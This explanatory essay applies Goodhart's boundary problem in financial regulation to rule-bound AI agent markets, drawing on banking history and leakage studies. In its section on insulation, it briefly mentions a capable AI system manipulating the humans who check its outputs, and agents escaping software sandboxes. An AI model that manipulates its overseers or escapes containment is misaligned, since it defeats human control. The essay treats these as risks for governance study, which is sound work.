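# The boundary problem in financial regulation and whether it applies to AI agent sandboxes

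## Regulated perimeters in finance and sandboxes for AI agents

The British economist Charles Goodhart argued that when financial rules are strict enough to lower returns inside a regulated sector, business shifts to less regulated substitutes outside it. This is known as the boundary problem. Goodhart had banks in mind, but the same problem may arise in markets for AI agents, software that can plan and act on someone's behalf, including by spending money. Since 2025, researchers have proposed separate, rule-bound markets for these agents. A stricter rule in such a market might make the agents' dealings safer, or it might move them somewhere without that rule.

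### Banks and the line around them

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw whenever they like, and lends the money out for years. It makes money by charging borrowers more interest than it pays depositors. Borrowers may fail to repay, or too many depositors may want their money on the same day. Even a sound bank cannot pay all its depositors at once, because it has lent most of the money out.

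A capital requirement deals with bad loans by making a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with its owners' money instead of borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and the requirement is 8 percent, ignoring the risk weights that real requirements apply. The owners put in the required $8 million and depositors supply the rest. If the bank loses $5 million on bad loans, the owners bear the whole loss. If it loses $10 million, the owners lose everything and the depositors are $2 million short. A higher requirement makes losses to depositors less likely, but it also tends to make loans more expensive to fund, because owners generally want a higher return than depositors do.

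Deposit insurance discourages bank runs. A fund, usually backed by the state, promises to repay depositors up to some limit if their bank fails, so most of them have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Banks typically pay premiums for this insurance, but they also benefit from being regulated, because people accept a lower interest rate on insured deposits.

In shadow banking, firms that are not banks do much the same business as banks, using short-term money to fund long-term lending. The usual examples are money market funds, which pool savings to buy short-term debt and let savers withdraw at short notice, and investment vehicles that borrow for a few weeks at a time to hold bundles of mortgages. Most of this activity is legal. These firms do not have to meet banks' capital requirements, and their customers do not have deposit insurance, even though a money market fund can look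 very like a bank account to a saver.

The regulated perimeter separates the firms or activities that a set of rules covers from those it does not. Each set of rules has its own perimeter. A money market fund, for example, is outside the banking perimeter, but securities regulators still oversee it. Similarly, a market for AI agents that is outside one operator's rules may still be subject to consumer law or money laundering rules.

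### Sandbox economies

The counterpart in AI is the sandbox economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and their AI assistants bid for it through a third agent. One assistant yields and receives compensation in a currency that only agents use, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

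Sandbox economies differ in their origins and in how permeable their boundaries are. People build intentional sandboxes, perhaps for safe experiments, while emergent ones form without a plan as agents begin trading widely. Either kind may be permeable or impermeable, depending on how much events inside the sandbox affect the outside economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues concede that an emergent and fully permeable sandbox amounts to AI agents simply taking part in the ordinary economy. They think this is where things are heading, but they want a less permeable boundary because they fear contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the stock market. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the wider economy if there were no barrier between them.

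Sealing the sandbox completely would remove that danger, but "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", they write. The assistants in the example are trying to book a real hotel room, so at some stage an agent has to deal with a hotel that wants to be paid in ordinary money.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe permeability as a "controllable design variable" and as a collective property that no single actor controls, which matters for an analogy with banking. The two descriptions are compatible only if the control is joint. A firm that runs one agent market can decide who trades there and what may pass in and out, but not how many agents trade elsewhere. Changing the permeability of the whole system therefore means solving a collective action problem, and they cite the difficulty of this as a reason to expect the permeable outcome by default.

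In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat finds permeability too coarse a concept for regulation and splits it into six gates: legal standing, financial infrastructure, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power and energy, and the labour market. An agent economy might have free access to digital platforms but no legal capacity to own anything. The danger of opening one gate depends on which others are open. For example, an agent with a bank account is more worrying if it can also sell its work and buy computing power with the proceeds.

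Permeability, which concerns effects that cross the boundary, is different from the boundary problem, which concerns whether business takes place inside or outside it. An operator could prevent any crash in a market from spreading beyond it and still face the boundary problem, because all the trading could be taking place elsewhere.

"Operator" here means whoever sets and enforces the rules of a sandbox. The principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, stresses that the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software chooses and pays. According to Donnat, the principal sets the agent's goals and the limits on what it may do, although an AI system with enough freedom can end up doing part of this itself. Ordinarily, then, the principal would decide whether to take business out of a sandbox, but an agent told to find the cheapest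 venue could take it out without anyone having considered doing so.

### Insulation and the leakage problem

The most explicit proposal for a controlled boundary came in December 2025 from much the same group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of specialised agents that pass work to one another and have the full range of abilities only as a group. Testing agents one at a time could miss this, so the paper proposes safeguards on the market in which they interact.

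Insulation is first on their list. The agent market would operate apart from the open internet, real-world financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways rather than by browsing the web directly. A human would first check any output with consequences outside the market, such as a payment, a message or running code. Complete insulation would give strong protection but make the market economically unrealistic, so they propose a permeable sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every channel.

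That leaves a conflict between safety and usefulness, which the paper calls the leakage problem. The market is useful because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a way for dangerous capabilities to get out. Human checking helps only up to a point, because checkers could not keep up with high enough volumes and a very capable system might try to manipulate them. The paper offers no general solution and recommends trying different designs, beginning with narrow uses.

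"Leakage" in this sense is harm that escapes through the sandbox's own channels. Business that moves to another market never passes through those channels, so tighter gates won't stop it and, if they are slow, might make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues do warn that costly safety checks could put careful agents at a disadvantage against careless ones, but that concern is about competition inside the market.

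### Other sandboxes, and Goodhart's other idea

Financial regulators also run sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), it let firms test new products under supervision with temporary relief from some requirements, and more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the approach by the early 2020s. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds some evidence that participating firms benefit but very little evidence about the effects on anyone else. Firms apply to enter these sandboxes because the rules inside are lighter, whereas an insulated sandbox economy would impose heavier rules inside, so firms might want to leave.

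In computing, a sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Agents with low-level access to a computer often run in one. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes showing users how healthy such a sandbox is, including any sign of activity leaking from it. The insulation proposal puts each agent in its own software sandbox inside the larger sandbox of the market. Although an agent that breaks out of its software sandbox has breached security, a principal who takes an agent's business to a different market has usually done nothing wrong.

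Goodhart's law, a much better known idea from the same economist, is usually put as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unlike the boundary problem, which is about where business goes, the law is about what happens to a statistic when people have reason to inflate it. It matters to anyone trying to count how much agents trade, because some of the available counts are very poor.

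### Agent markets in late 2026

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is the most widely used open system for payments by agents. An agent requests data or a computing service, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay in a stablecoin, usually a digital token pegged to the dollar, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026) reported that x402 had handled more than 165 million transactions, worth roughly $50 million, by late April.

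Payment volume is not a reliable sign of genuine trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the protocol's main blockchain, from September 2025 to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 21 percent were fictitious, with wallets paying themselves or money moving in a closed loop. Another 64 percent passed between wallets in the same linked cluster, which might be faked trade or a platform's internal bookkeeping, but in either case is not trade between independent parties. Genuine trade between separate parties was worth at most $20.3 million, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. The true value lies between those two figures. Because facilitators pay the fees, anyone with a reason to inflate their activity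 can do so at almost no cost.

x402 is hardly closed. Ling and colleagues describe it as permissionless, with no authoritative registry of participants. Gong contrasts public blockchains, where a wallet controlled by software can start trading immediately, with conventional finance, where somebody must open an account, pass identity checks and accept liability before a software agent can trade.

Other agent-to-agent markets are new or tiny. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported in June that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October, agents bought coffee and paid one another for services, for a total of a little over $1,000 that day, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The closest thing to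 an intentional sandbox was probably the experiment described in *Project Deal*, by the AI company Anthropic, in which AI models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of employees in one office for a week in December 2025 and struck 186 deals. The experiment had closed membership and a clear operator, but it was still permeable because the employees brought in and handed over the physical goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls.

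The firmer barriers are in retail, although agents there mostly buy from shops and seldom from one another. Amazon keeps search, payment and delivery for its own shopping agent inside its own systems. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported ahead of the holiday season that Amazon has also blocked a Meta agent from its site. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. These are commercial decisions by individual shops about whom to serve and on what terms. Other developments point towards easier connection. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were working on common protocols for agents.

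None of this amounts to the insulated market described in the December 2025 proposal. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that agents may need to be built to use only approved protocols or platforms, which would give a sandbox something like a legal perimeter. They found that even the basic infrastructure for identifying and registering agents was missing when they wrote the paper.

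### The question for an operator

No published work seems to have applied Goodhart's boundary argument to agent sandboxes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) applies the calculation of expected loss on a loan to the harm that a single agent might do, then models how trouble could spread between agents, but it does not address where the agents' activity takes place. The closest work is a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, in which Denton (2025) proposes ringfencing agents' money, with compulsory registration of the wallets they control, caps on their spending and powers to cut them off. He acknowledges that agents could avoid these controls by holding cryptocurrency. He replies that most meaningful economic activity still runs through the regulated financial system, that anyone moving between cryptocurrency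 and ordinary money has to pass a point the authorities can monitor, and that enforcement need not be perfect. This reply is sensible, but Denton does not estimate how much activity would move outside the regulated system, or ask whether stricter caps would move more of it.

When an operator tightens a rule inside its sandbox, firms may comply, stop the affected activity or move it elsewhere. Suppose a new rule requires every agent to post a bond before it takes on high-stakes work. A firm that has been using the market for such work could post the bond, stop using agents for the work, or send the same agents to a market that requires no bond. The operator's own records would show the same fall in activity in the last two cases.

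## How tighter rules push business across a boundary

Goodhart published *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) in the middle of the financial crisis. He accepted that the urgent task might be to close the obvious gaps in the rules, but he focused on the boundary problem, which he expected to arise in almost any system of financial regulation whose rules had a real effect.

A longer version appeared the following year as an appendix to *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), a report Goodhart wrote with four co-authors. The appendix sets out the argument in detail and applies it to several proposed reforms, including one of Goodhart's own.

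### From lower returns to a run

An effective rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which often lowers their profits. If a bank's capital requirement rises from 8 to 12 percent, for example, the bank must replace $4 of deposits with $4 of its owners' money for every $100 it lends. If depositors accept 3 percent a year and owners want 10 percent, the change costs the bank 28 cents a year on each $100 loan. The true cost may be lower, since owners might accept a smaller return from a safer bank. A lender outside the banking perimeter doesn't bear this cost, so it can charge borrowers a little less or keep the difference.

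Customers and investors may then switch to firms outside the boundary, or regulated firms may open connected operations there to keep the business, as banks did with off-balance-sheet conduits before 2007. A customer who uses a connected operation may still, in effect, be dealing with the same bank.

Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that a regulator could contain firms outside the perimeter by cutting their links to regulated banks, which they often rely on for payments and emergency credit. A foreign bank could supply the same services, or hedge funds could set up their own central institution to do so. If business outside the perimeter is visibly more profitable for enough years, they argue, it will attract funding "one way or another". On this view, a regulator can't consider only the substitutes that already exist, because a lasting difference in returns gives people a reason to build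 new ones.

In a crisis the flow reverses. Trouble usually starts in the unprotected sector, and creditors there move their money somewhere safer, typically to the protected banks. The firms they leave have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the crisis worse. Brunnermeier and colleagues think that combining tight constraints on one side of a boundary with no protection on the other "almost guarantees" this cycle, in which money moves out gradually in good times and returns quickly in bad ones. The return depends on protection inside the perimeter, which an agent sandbox may or may not offer.

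### Narrow banks

The main example in the appendix is narrow banking, an old proposal for making deposits safe. A narrow bank could hold only safe assets that it can sell quickly. Deposit insurance would cover only narrow banks, which would also run the payment system. All other financial firms could take any risks, but would get no public help if they failed.

But safe assets earn little, so a narrow bank can't pay its depositors much interest or offer them services such as overdrafts. In normal times most people would prefer the broader banks, which would grow faster, do most of the lending to households and firms, and handle a large share of payments. The safety net would then cover only a small part of the system, which few people would use until a panic sent everyone back to it. Britain's Post Office Savings Bank and Trustee Savings Bank were something like narrow banks in the 19th century,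 but according to Brunnermeier and colleagues, nobody seriously considered limiting official protection to them.

A government could try to enforce the boundary by forbidding broader banks to offer payment services. Brunnermeier and colleagues raise four objections. Once enough voters have money in a class of firm, they will demand protection for it and get it, as happened with American money market funds. A ban is also illiberal, and banks could often get around it by passing payments through an associated narrow bank. Finally, governments worry about more than payments and small depositors. The investment bank Bear Stearns and the mortgage company Fannie Mae had no small depositors and were not central to the payment system, yet the US authorities stepped in to support both. Brunnermeier and colleagues still accept that legal prohibitions may sometimes help to police a boundary.

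Narrow banking is an extreme case because the restriction that makes the banks safe also makes them unattractive. Similarly, an agent market that permitted only harmless tasks might never have a serious accident, but firms would take their valuable work elsewhere.

### Goodhart's own proposal

Goodhart and Avinash Persaud, a co-author of the report, had proposed capital requirements that rise when lending and asset prices are growing quickly and fall in a downturn. They wanted regulation to counteract bankers' tendency to lend too much in a boom and too little afterwards. Existing rules did the reverse, restraining banks little in the boom and more in the slump.

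If this works as intended, banks expand less in a boom than they otherwise would. Their returns then fall behind their unregulated competitors' just when lending looks most profitable. Money moves to those competitors and comes back in the crash. Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their proposals are "just as subject to this generic boundary problem as any other".

They do question whether the higher requirement is really a burden, since hidden risks build up during a boom and a far-sighted manager would hold more capital anyway. But few managers can sit out a boom while their competitors are gaining market share. Business therefore moves across the boundary because of the burden managers see at the time, even if they are wrong about it. The same would hold in an agent market, where a firm that underestimates how often agents cheat will see a screening rule as almost entirely a burden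 and may leave a market that is protecting it.

Brunnermeier and colleagues reject two ways of removing the boundary that causes the trouble, which are to regulate no financial firm or to regulate all of them alike. They expect that voters would not accept the results of a system with no regulation, known as free banking. A boundary of sorts would remain even then, because cash can't default and deposits can, so people would hold deposits in good times and rush back to cash in a panic. Most countries took the second approach until the 1960s, but they think it is incompatible with a free-market economy. It might also require controls on moving money abroad, since business could otherwise leave the country. They conclude that regulators will always have a boundary to manage. The operator of an agent market is even less able to avoid one, since it has no authority over other people's markets.

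### When rules raise profits

Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009) noted an exception to this argument in a footnote to the January 2009 conference draft of *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*. Regulation often lowers profits, they explained, but it sometimes raises them, either for a good reason, such as customers buying more because they trust the product, or for a bad one, such as rules that keep out competitors. The footnote is missing from the published report, in what looks like a printing error. The word "often" still has a footnote there, but the notes have slipped by one place and it now leads to a remark about narrow banking.

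Because of this exception, tighter rules could move business in either direction across the boundary. For some banks, the cheaper funding that comes with deposit insurance may be worth more than the cost of following the rules. Likewise, requiring every agent to post a bond might bring firms into a market if it let them trust the agents they dealt with there.

Profits that come from keeping out competitors cause an operator more trouble. Firms already inside don't want to leave, so the operator sees no exits. Firms that can't get in may start up elsewhere, and they will never appear in the operator's records.

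### Kane's dialectic

The American economist Edward Kane described regulated firms and their regulators as being in a contest decades before Goodhart did. Regulators impose a rule, firms find a way around it, and regulators respond with another rule. Kane called this process the regulatory dialectic, and in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* he used it to explain how American deposit-taking institutions changed in the 1960s and 1970s.

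Kane hypothesizes that bank managers adapt to new circumstances better, on average, than the managers of the several competing agencies that oversee them. When technology and markets change quickly, he suggests, avoidance speeds up and the official response slows down, which can overwhelm traditional regulation. This is a useful addition to Goodhart's argument, which barely covers timing. It also seems relevant to AI agents, because developers can change how the agents work much faster than most authorities can write a rule.

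Brunnermeier and colleagues also use the word "dialectic", and expect the contest to make rules more complicated but no harder to get around. Their example is Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, which grew into the much more complicated Basel II. At the conference on their report, Lucas Papademos of the European Central Bank warned that a more complex measure of capital would lead banks to invent more complex ways of bypassing it.

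Kane, who was at the same conference, thought the report was wrong to emphasize boundaries. He saw supervisors' incentives as the central problem, because lobbying and political pressure discourage them from acting and nobody measures how well they protect taxpayers. He wanted supervisors to estimate the public subsidy each institution receives and to be held accountable for the result. This is a serious objection, because redrawing a perimeter achieves little if supervisors are reluctant to enforce it. But diligent supervisors would still face the boundary problem, since firms could do the same business elsewhere, and more of them might do so than under lax supervision.

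Firms can also avoid a rule without leaving the market it covers. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that when a rule applies only above a certain size, activity tends to cluster just below it. If the operator of an agent market required a bond for high-stakes work, a firm might divide one large job into twenty small ones, none of which needed a bond.

### Borders between countries and online

American financial law had long set boundaries on both what firms could do and where they could do it. Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* describes how the law kept different types of financial firm apart, for example by barring deposit-takers from various kinds of insurance and securities business, and limited what firms could do outside their home area.

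*Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) describes one border between regulated firms and firms with lighter regulation or none, and another between states with different laws. Business can cross both. A bank that finds a rule expensive might move the affected business to an unregulated affiliate at home, or to a regulated one in a country without that rule.

*Border Problems II* (Allen and Lastra, 2018) adds a third border, between the conventional economy and cyberspace. It gives three reasons why online finance may strain existing rules: it offers products that regulators have not yet covered, it uses forms of organisation that the law may not recognise, and it is hard to assign to any one territory. The paper compares financial activity to water flowing downhill, and points to sales of digital tokens in which young companies raised large sums from investors. Many of these sales in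 effect avoided the disclosure rules that would have applied to a sale of shares. The paper also cites research on China suggesting that online lending between individuals may have helped borrowers get around limits on mortgage size.

Allen and Lastra acknowledge that the additional borders may not differ fundamentally from the original one. A foreign firm is unregulated from the viewpoint of any country whose rules don't apply to it, and online activity that no state covers is one kind of unregulated activity. They treat the borders separately because each raises its own legal questions, such as which country's courts have authority over an online transaction.

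In a footnote they expect that non-human agents with some legal standing may soon act in cyberspace, but they leave the subject aside. For agent markets, the border with cyberspace is probably the least informative of the three. A strict agent market and a lax one are both online, so a firm that switches between them doesn't cross that border. The two markets differ in their rules and in who enforces them, so the relevant boundary is Goodhart's original one.

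### A condition for leaving

None of these papers reduces the argument to a formula, but a simplified one helps show how its parts fit together. Suppose a firm uses agents for some kind of work inside a sandbox, with all amounts measured per $100 of that work. Let v be the work's value to the firm before counting any effect of the rules. The rules cost the firm c and bring it benefits worth b that it can't get outside the sandbox. If the firm stays, it ends up with v − c + b.

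If it leaves, it avoids c and gives up b. It also loses d, because the outside substitute does the job less well, and it pays a moving cost m. It ends up with v − d − m. Leaving is better than staying when

c − b > d + m.

The left side is the return gap, and the right side is the total disadvantage of leaving. The value of the work, v, cancels because it is the same in both places. Each disadvantage should be counted only once. For example, losing a way to settle disputes that the sandbox's rules provide belongs in b, while having fewer agents to choose from in the outside market belongs in d.

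The figures below are invented for a firm facing a rule that requires agents to post a bond. All amounts are in dollars per $100 of work.

| Situation | c | b | d | m | c − b | d + m | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rule, good substitute | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | stays |
| Strict rule, good substitute | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | leaves |
| Strict rule, poor substitute | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | stays |
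| Very strict rule, poor substitute | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | leaves |
| Strict rule with larger benefits, good substitute | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | stays |

Goodhart's argument needs a substitute outside the boundary, participants who can move to it, and a gain from moving. The table shows that these three conditions trade off against one another. A firm with only a poor substitute stays inside when the rule is strict but leaves when it is very strict. An operator who finds that the alternatives are bad has therefore learned how much room there is to tighten the rules, but can still tighten them too far. One condition settles the matter only in extreme cases. If no substitute exists, d is at least as large as the whole value of the work, so the firm can't gain by leaving. If the benefits of the rules match their costs, the rules give the firm no reason to leave.

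The moving cost per $100 of work is lower for firms with more work to move. Suppose it costs $10,000 to connect a firm's agents to another market. A firm with $1 million of work to move would pay $1 per $100, as in the table. A firm with $100,000 of work would pay $10 per $100, which is enough to keep it inside in every row. The largest users may therefore leave first, and an operator that counts departing firms rather than departing business could easily underestimate the loss.

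A newcomer has to set up somewhere, so if the two markets cost about the same to join, m is roughly zero. It will then choose the outside market whenever c − b is greater than d. Under the mild rule with a good substitute, c − b is $1. Existing users stay because moving would cost them $1.50, but a newcomer would lose only 50 cents by choosing the outside market, so it sets up there. Newcomers can therefore start going elsewhere before the operator sees any existing users leave.

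The condition compares only leaving and staying, but a firm can also stop doing the work. Under the strict rule with the poor substitute, staying is better than leaving. However, given the $3 gap, staying is worthwhile only if the work was worth more than $3 per $100 to begin with. Firms will stop doing less valuable work, and the operator may mistake that for exit.

A tighter rule causes a firm to leave only if the firm was better off inside before the rule and is better off outside after it. Firms that were already better off outside would have left anyway, perhaps a little later. Firms that depend heavily on the sandbox may stay despite a large increase in cost. The effect of a rule therefore depends on how many firms were close to leaving before it came in, and how much work they had.

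The formula also assumes that each firm decides independently. In practice, d may fall as firms leave, because the outside market becomes more useful as it gains agents and customers, and the first departures could then lead to many more. In other cases, the outside market may become so crowded and expensive that the movement slows and stops. The formula can't be used to predict which will happen.

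### Testing the argument

Some of Goodhart's argument is true by definition or logic. A rule that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective in his sense, and a firm can't gain from having fewer options if nothing else changes. But a rule usually applies to many firms at once, and when they all change together, each may gain because customers trust them more or because they compete less. Whether a particular rule lowers returns is therefore an empirical question, and the missing footnote shows that Goodhart knew this.

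How much business moves is also an empirical question. Business will switch to the unregulated sector only if the substitutes are good enough and moving is cheap enough, although Brunnermeier and colleagues write as if it were settled that there "will be" a switch. Firms may also restore their profits without moving. At the conference, Jean-Pierre Landau of the Banque de France pointed out that a higher capital charge on one category of assets might lead banks to buy the riskiest assets within that category. That would be a bad result, but it wouldn't be a boundary problem, because the business would stay in the regulated sector.

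The appendix gives examples but does not estimate how much business any rule displaced. In the case of the British fringe banks of the early 1970s, the authors say that the constraints on mainstream lenders were only partly regulatory. They also place highly regulated institutions, rather than firms that had escaped regulation, at the heart of the 2007–09 crisis. This is compatible with the boundary argument, since regulated banks were connected to many of the vehicles outside the boundary, but it makes the crisis weak evidence of how much business the rules pushed out. Allen and Lastra's examples have a similar limitation. Investors may have bought digital tokens because they expected prices to rise, in which case sales would have boomed even if share offerings had needed no paperwork.

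A more awkward problem is that the argument can be stated so that nothing would count against it. Brunnermeier and colleagues remark that if regulated firms are not trying to avoid a rule, the rule may simply be ineffective. Elsewhere they say that Basel II was popular with large international banks because it did not constrain them during booms. Both remarks may be right. But if avoidance shows that a rule is effective and the absence of avoidance shows that it isn't, then the claim that effective rules cause avoidance can never be shown to be false. The formula can be misused in the same way, because anyone who sees a firm stay put can say that its moving cost must have been high.

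One can avoid this problem by establishing whether a rule is effective without looking at whether business has moved. For a capital requirement, one could check whether banks hold more capital than they would have chosen, or whether they charge more for loans. For the agent bond, the operator could check whether agents that used to take high-stakes work without a bond now post one, and what that costs them. Before the rule takes effect, the operator would also need to estimate b, d and m separately for large and small users, and write down which groups it expects to leave.

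The argument could then be proved wrong. If the rule is clearly raising costs, and firms with a return gap well above their cost of leaving have not left after a year or two, either the estimates were badly wrong or firms don't respond to returns as Goodhart supposed. Growth in outside markets alone would not confirm the argument, because agent markets may be growing everywhere. The operator would have to compare work that needs a bond with similar work that doesn't. If both kinds grow equally fast outside, the bond is probably not the cause.

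## Testing for close substitutes outside the sandbox

In the formula for leaving, d is what a firm loses because the outside alternative does the job less well. An operator needs a separate rough estimate of d for each kind of work.

A close substitute is a way of doing the same business outside the sandbox with little loss of value. It must do the same thing for the user, do it about as well, and be available now. Whether it does the same thing depends on what the user wants, not on how similar the technology is. A traveller can get the same room through a hotel's website or an agent market, even though the two look very different. Two agent marketplaces that run on identical software are not substitutes if one is full of translators and the other has only trading bots. Quality includes price, speed, mistakes and anything else the user cares about. A marketplace that has only been announced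 is not yet a substitute, but it may exist next year, so the operator will have to repeat the test.

An operator could test for close substitutes by having a sample of recent jobs done outside the sandbox. Suppose it tries 200 jobs of equal value. For 120 of them, the outside result is worth at most $1 less per $100 of work. Another 50 lose between $4 and $10 per $100, and the remaining 30 can't be done outside at all. If a new rule opened a return gap of $3 per $100, the 120 jobs would be at risk of moving outside, subject to moving costs, and the other 80 would not. The average loss across all the jobs would be a poor guide because a few jobs that are impossible to move would hide the many that are easy to move.

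A trial like this shows only what users could do. Researchers have better evidence of actual behaviour in finance, where they have observed customers switching across a regulatory perimeter.

### Foreign bank branches in Britain

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied lending by banks in Britain from 1998 to 2007. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. These minimums averaged 10.8 percent and ranged from 8 to 23 percent. The study used the regulator's 132 changes to these minimums.

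Foreign banks could operate in Britain through a subsidiary, which is a separate company, or through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank. The British regulator set the capital ratio for subsidiaries, while home-country regulators set it for branches, typically at 8 percent. The sample had 104 banks subject to the British rules, 56 of them foreign subsidiaries, and 173 branches that were not subject to them.

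The branches look like a close substitute by any of the tests above. They lent to British firms from offices in Britain, and in four sectors they already made at least 40 percent of the loans. Aiyar and colleagues expected bonds and loans from abroad to be worse substitutes for all but very large international firms. Bank loans come with detailed conditions written for each borrower, and the lender has to monitor the borrower afterwards, often using local knowledge that a lender abroad doesn't have.

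The researchers first checked that the rule affected the banks it covered. When a bank's required ratio rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. They allowed for differences in demand by tracking employment in the 14 sectors the banks lent to.

The branches' response was harder to measure. In a boom, regulated banks and branches both lend more, so a simple comparison of their lending could hide any substitution. Aiyar and colleagues therefore worked out which regulated lending each branch was competing with. Suppose 70 percent of a branch's loans go to property firms and 30 percent to manufacturers. Its reference group is regulated lending to those two sectors, weighted 70 to 30. If the regulator raises requirements for banks that lend heavily to property, this branch's competitors lend less, while there is little change in lending by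 the competitors of a branch that lends mostly to farmers.

They then used only the part of the change in regulated lending that could be predicted from changes in capital requirements. This technique, known as instrumental variables, removes the effect of booms and slumps, provided that the requirements affect branches only by changing what regulated banks do. It would fail if the regulator had raised requirements because it expected loans in some sector to go bad, since branches would have worried about the same loans. Aiyar and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the regulator's reviews concentrated on how banks were organised and how they reported, and because changes in a bank's bad loans did not predict changes in its requirement.

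When tighter requirements cut lending growth in a branch's reference group by 1 percentage point, the branch's own lending growth rose by 3 points on average. But the branches were much smaller than the regulated banks. Quarterly lending averaged £9.5 billion at a regulated bank and £630 million at a branch, or about £988 billion across all 104 banks and £109 billion across all 173 branches. A 1 percent fall in the banks' total is £9.9 billion, and a 3 percent rise in the branches' total is £3.3 billion, so the branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. This fraction is the leak ratio, which is the rise outside the boundary divided by the fall inside it when the same rule causes both.

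The calculation is rough. It assumes that large branches responded as strongly, in percentage terms, as small ones, and a few large branches could change the total considerably. Aiyar and colleagues consider a third a lower bound because they did not count bonds or loans from abroad. They also warn against applying the figure to other countries or periods, since it depends on how large the branches are compared with the regulated banks.

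The comparison is also difficult because the regulator changed requirements for one bank at a time. A bank that faces a higher requirement alone is at a disadvantage against every other bank, so it may cut its lending more than it would if the requirement rose for all of them. An operator who imposes a bond on every agent in its market raises the requirement for all of them. However, British requirements tended to rise and fall together, and in preliminary tests the researchers found no sign that other regulated banks picked up the lost business.

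Some banking groups owned both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. Early results suggested that when the subsidiary's requirement rose, these groups moved loans to the branch, and that this shift was larger than the shift between unrelated lenders. This makes sense, because a borrower loses almost nothing when its loan moves within the same group. A company that already runs agents both inside and outside a sandbox would be in a similar position, so an operator should probably look at such companies first.

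Even though the branches were such close substitutes, they replaced only about a third of the cut in lending. An operator who finds a good substitute can conclude that business could leave, but not that most of it will.

### American mortgages

Outside alternatives can also grow for reasons unrelated to the rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the two causes in the American mortgage market. Shadow banks, meaning lenders that take no deposits, made about 30 percent of home loans in 2007 and 50 percent in 2015. Banks faced much heavier regulation over this period, but some shadow banks, known as fintech lenders, also moved almost the entire application process online.

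A mortgage does the same thing for a borrower whoever provides it, and lenders charged similar interest rates. Compared with banks lending to similar borrowers in the same area, ordinary shadow banks charged about 0.03 percentage points less and fintech lenders 0.13 points more. Fintech lenders still gained customers, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

Buchak and colleagues compared counties to test whether regulation was pushing business to shadow banks. They looked at four burdens that fell mainly on banks: rising capital ratios, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Shadow banks gained most where the local banks were most exposed to these burdens, as we would expect if regulation were pushing business to them. In counties where banks'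 capital ratios had risen by one standard deviation more, shadow banks gained an extra 3.4 percentage points of the market between 2008 and 2015. For the other three burdens, the figure was between 1.2 and 2 points. The timing also fits, because in counties that had relied on the lenient regulator, shadow banks' share jumped in 2011, the year it closed.

These comparisons explain why some counties changed more than others, but not how much of the national change was due to regulation. To estimate this, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, ordinary shadow banks and fintech lenders compete for borrowers. When they let regulation tighten but held online lending at its 2008 quality, the share of shadow banks rose by about 12 percentage points, or 60 percent of the actual 20-point increase. When they let online lending improve but held regulation fixed, the share rose by 6 points,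 or 30 percent of the increase. The model leaves the remaining 2 points unexplained. An earlier version of the paper attributed 55 percent of the increase to regulation and 35 percent to online lending.

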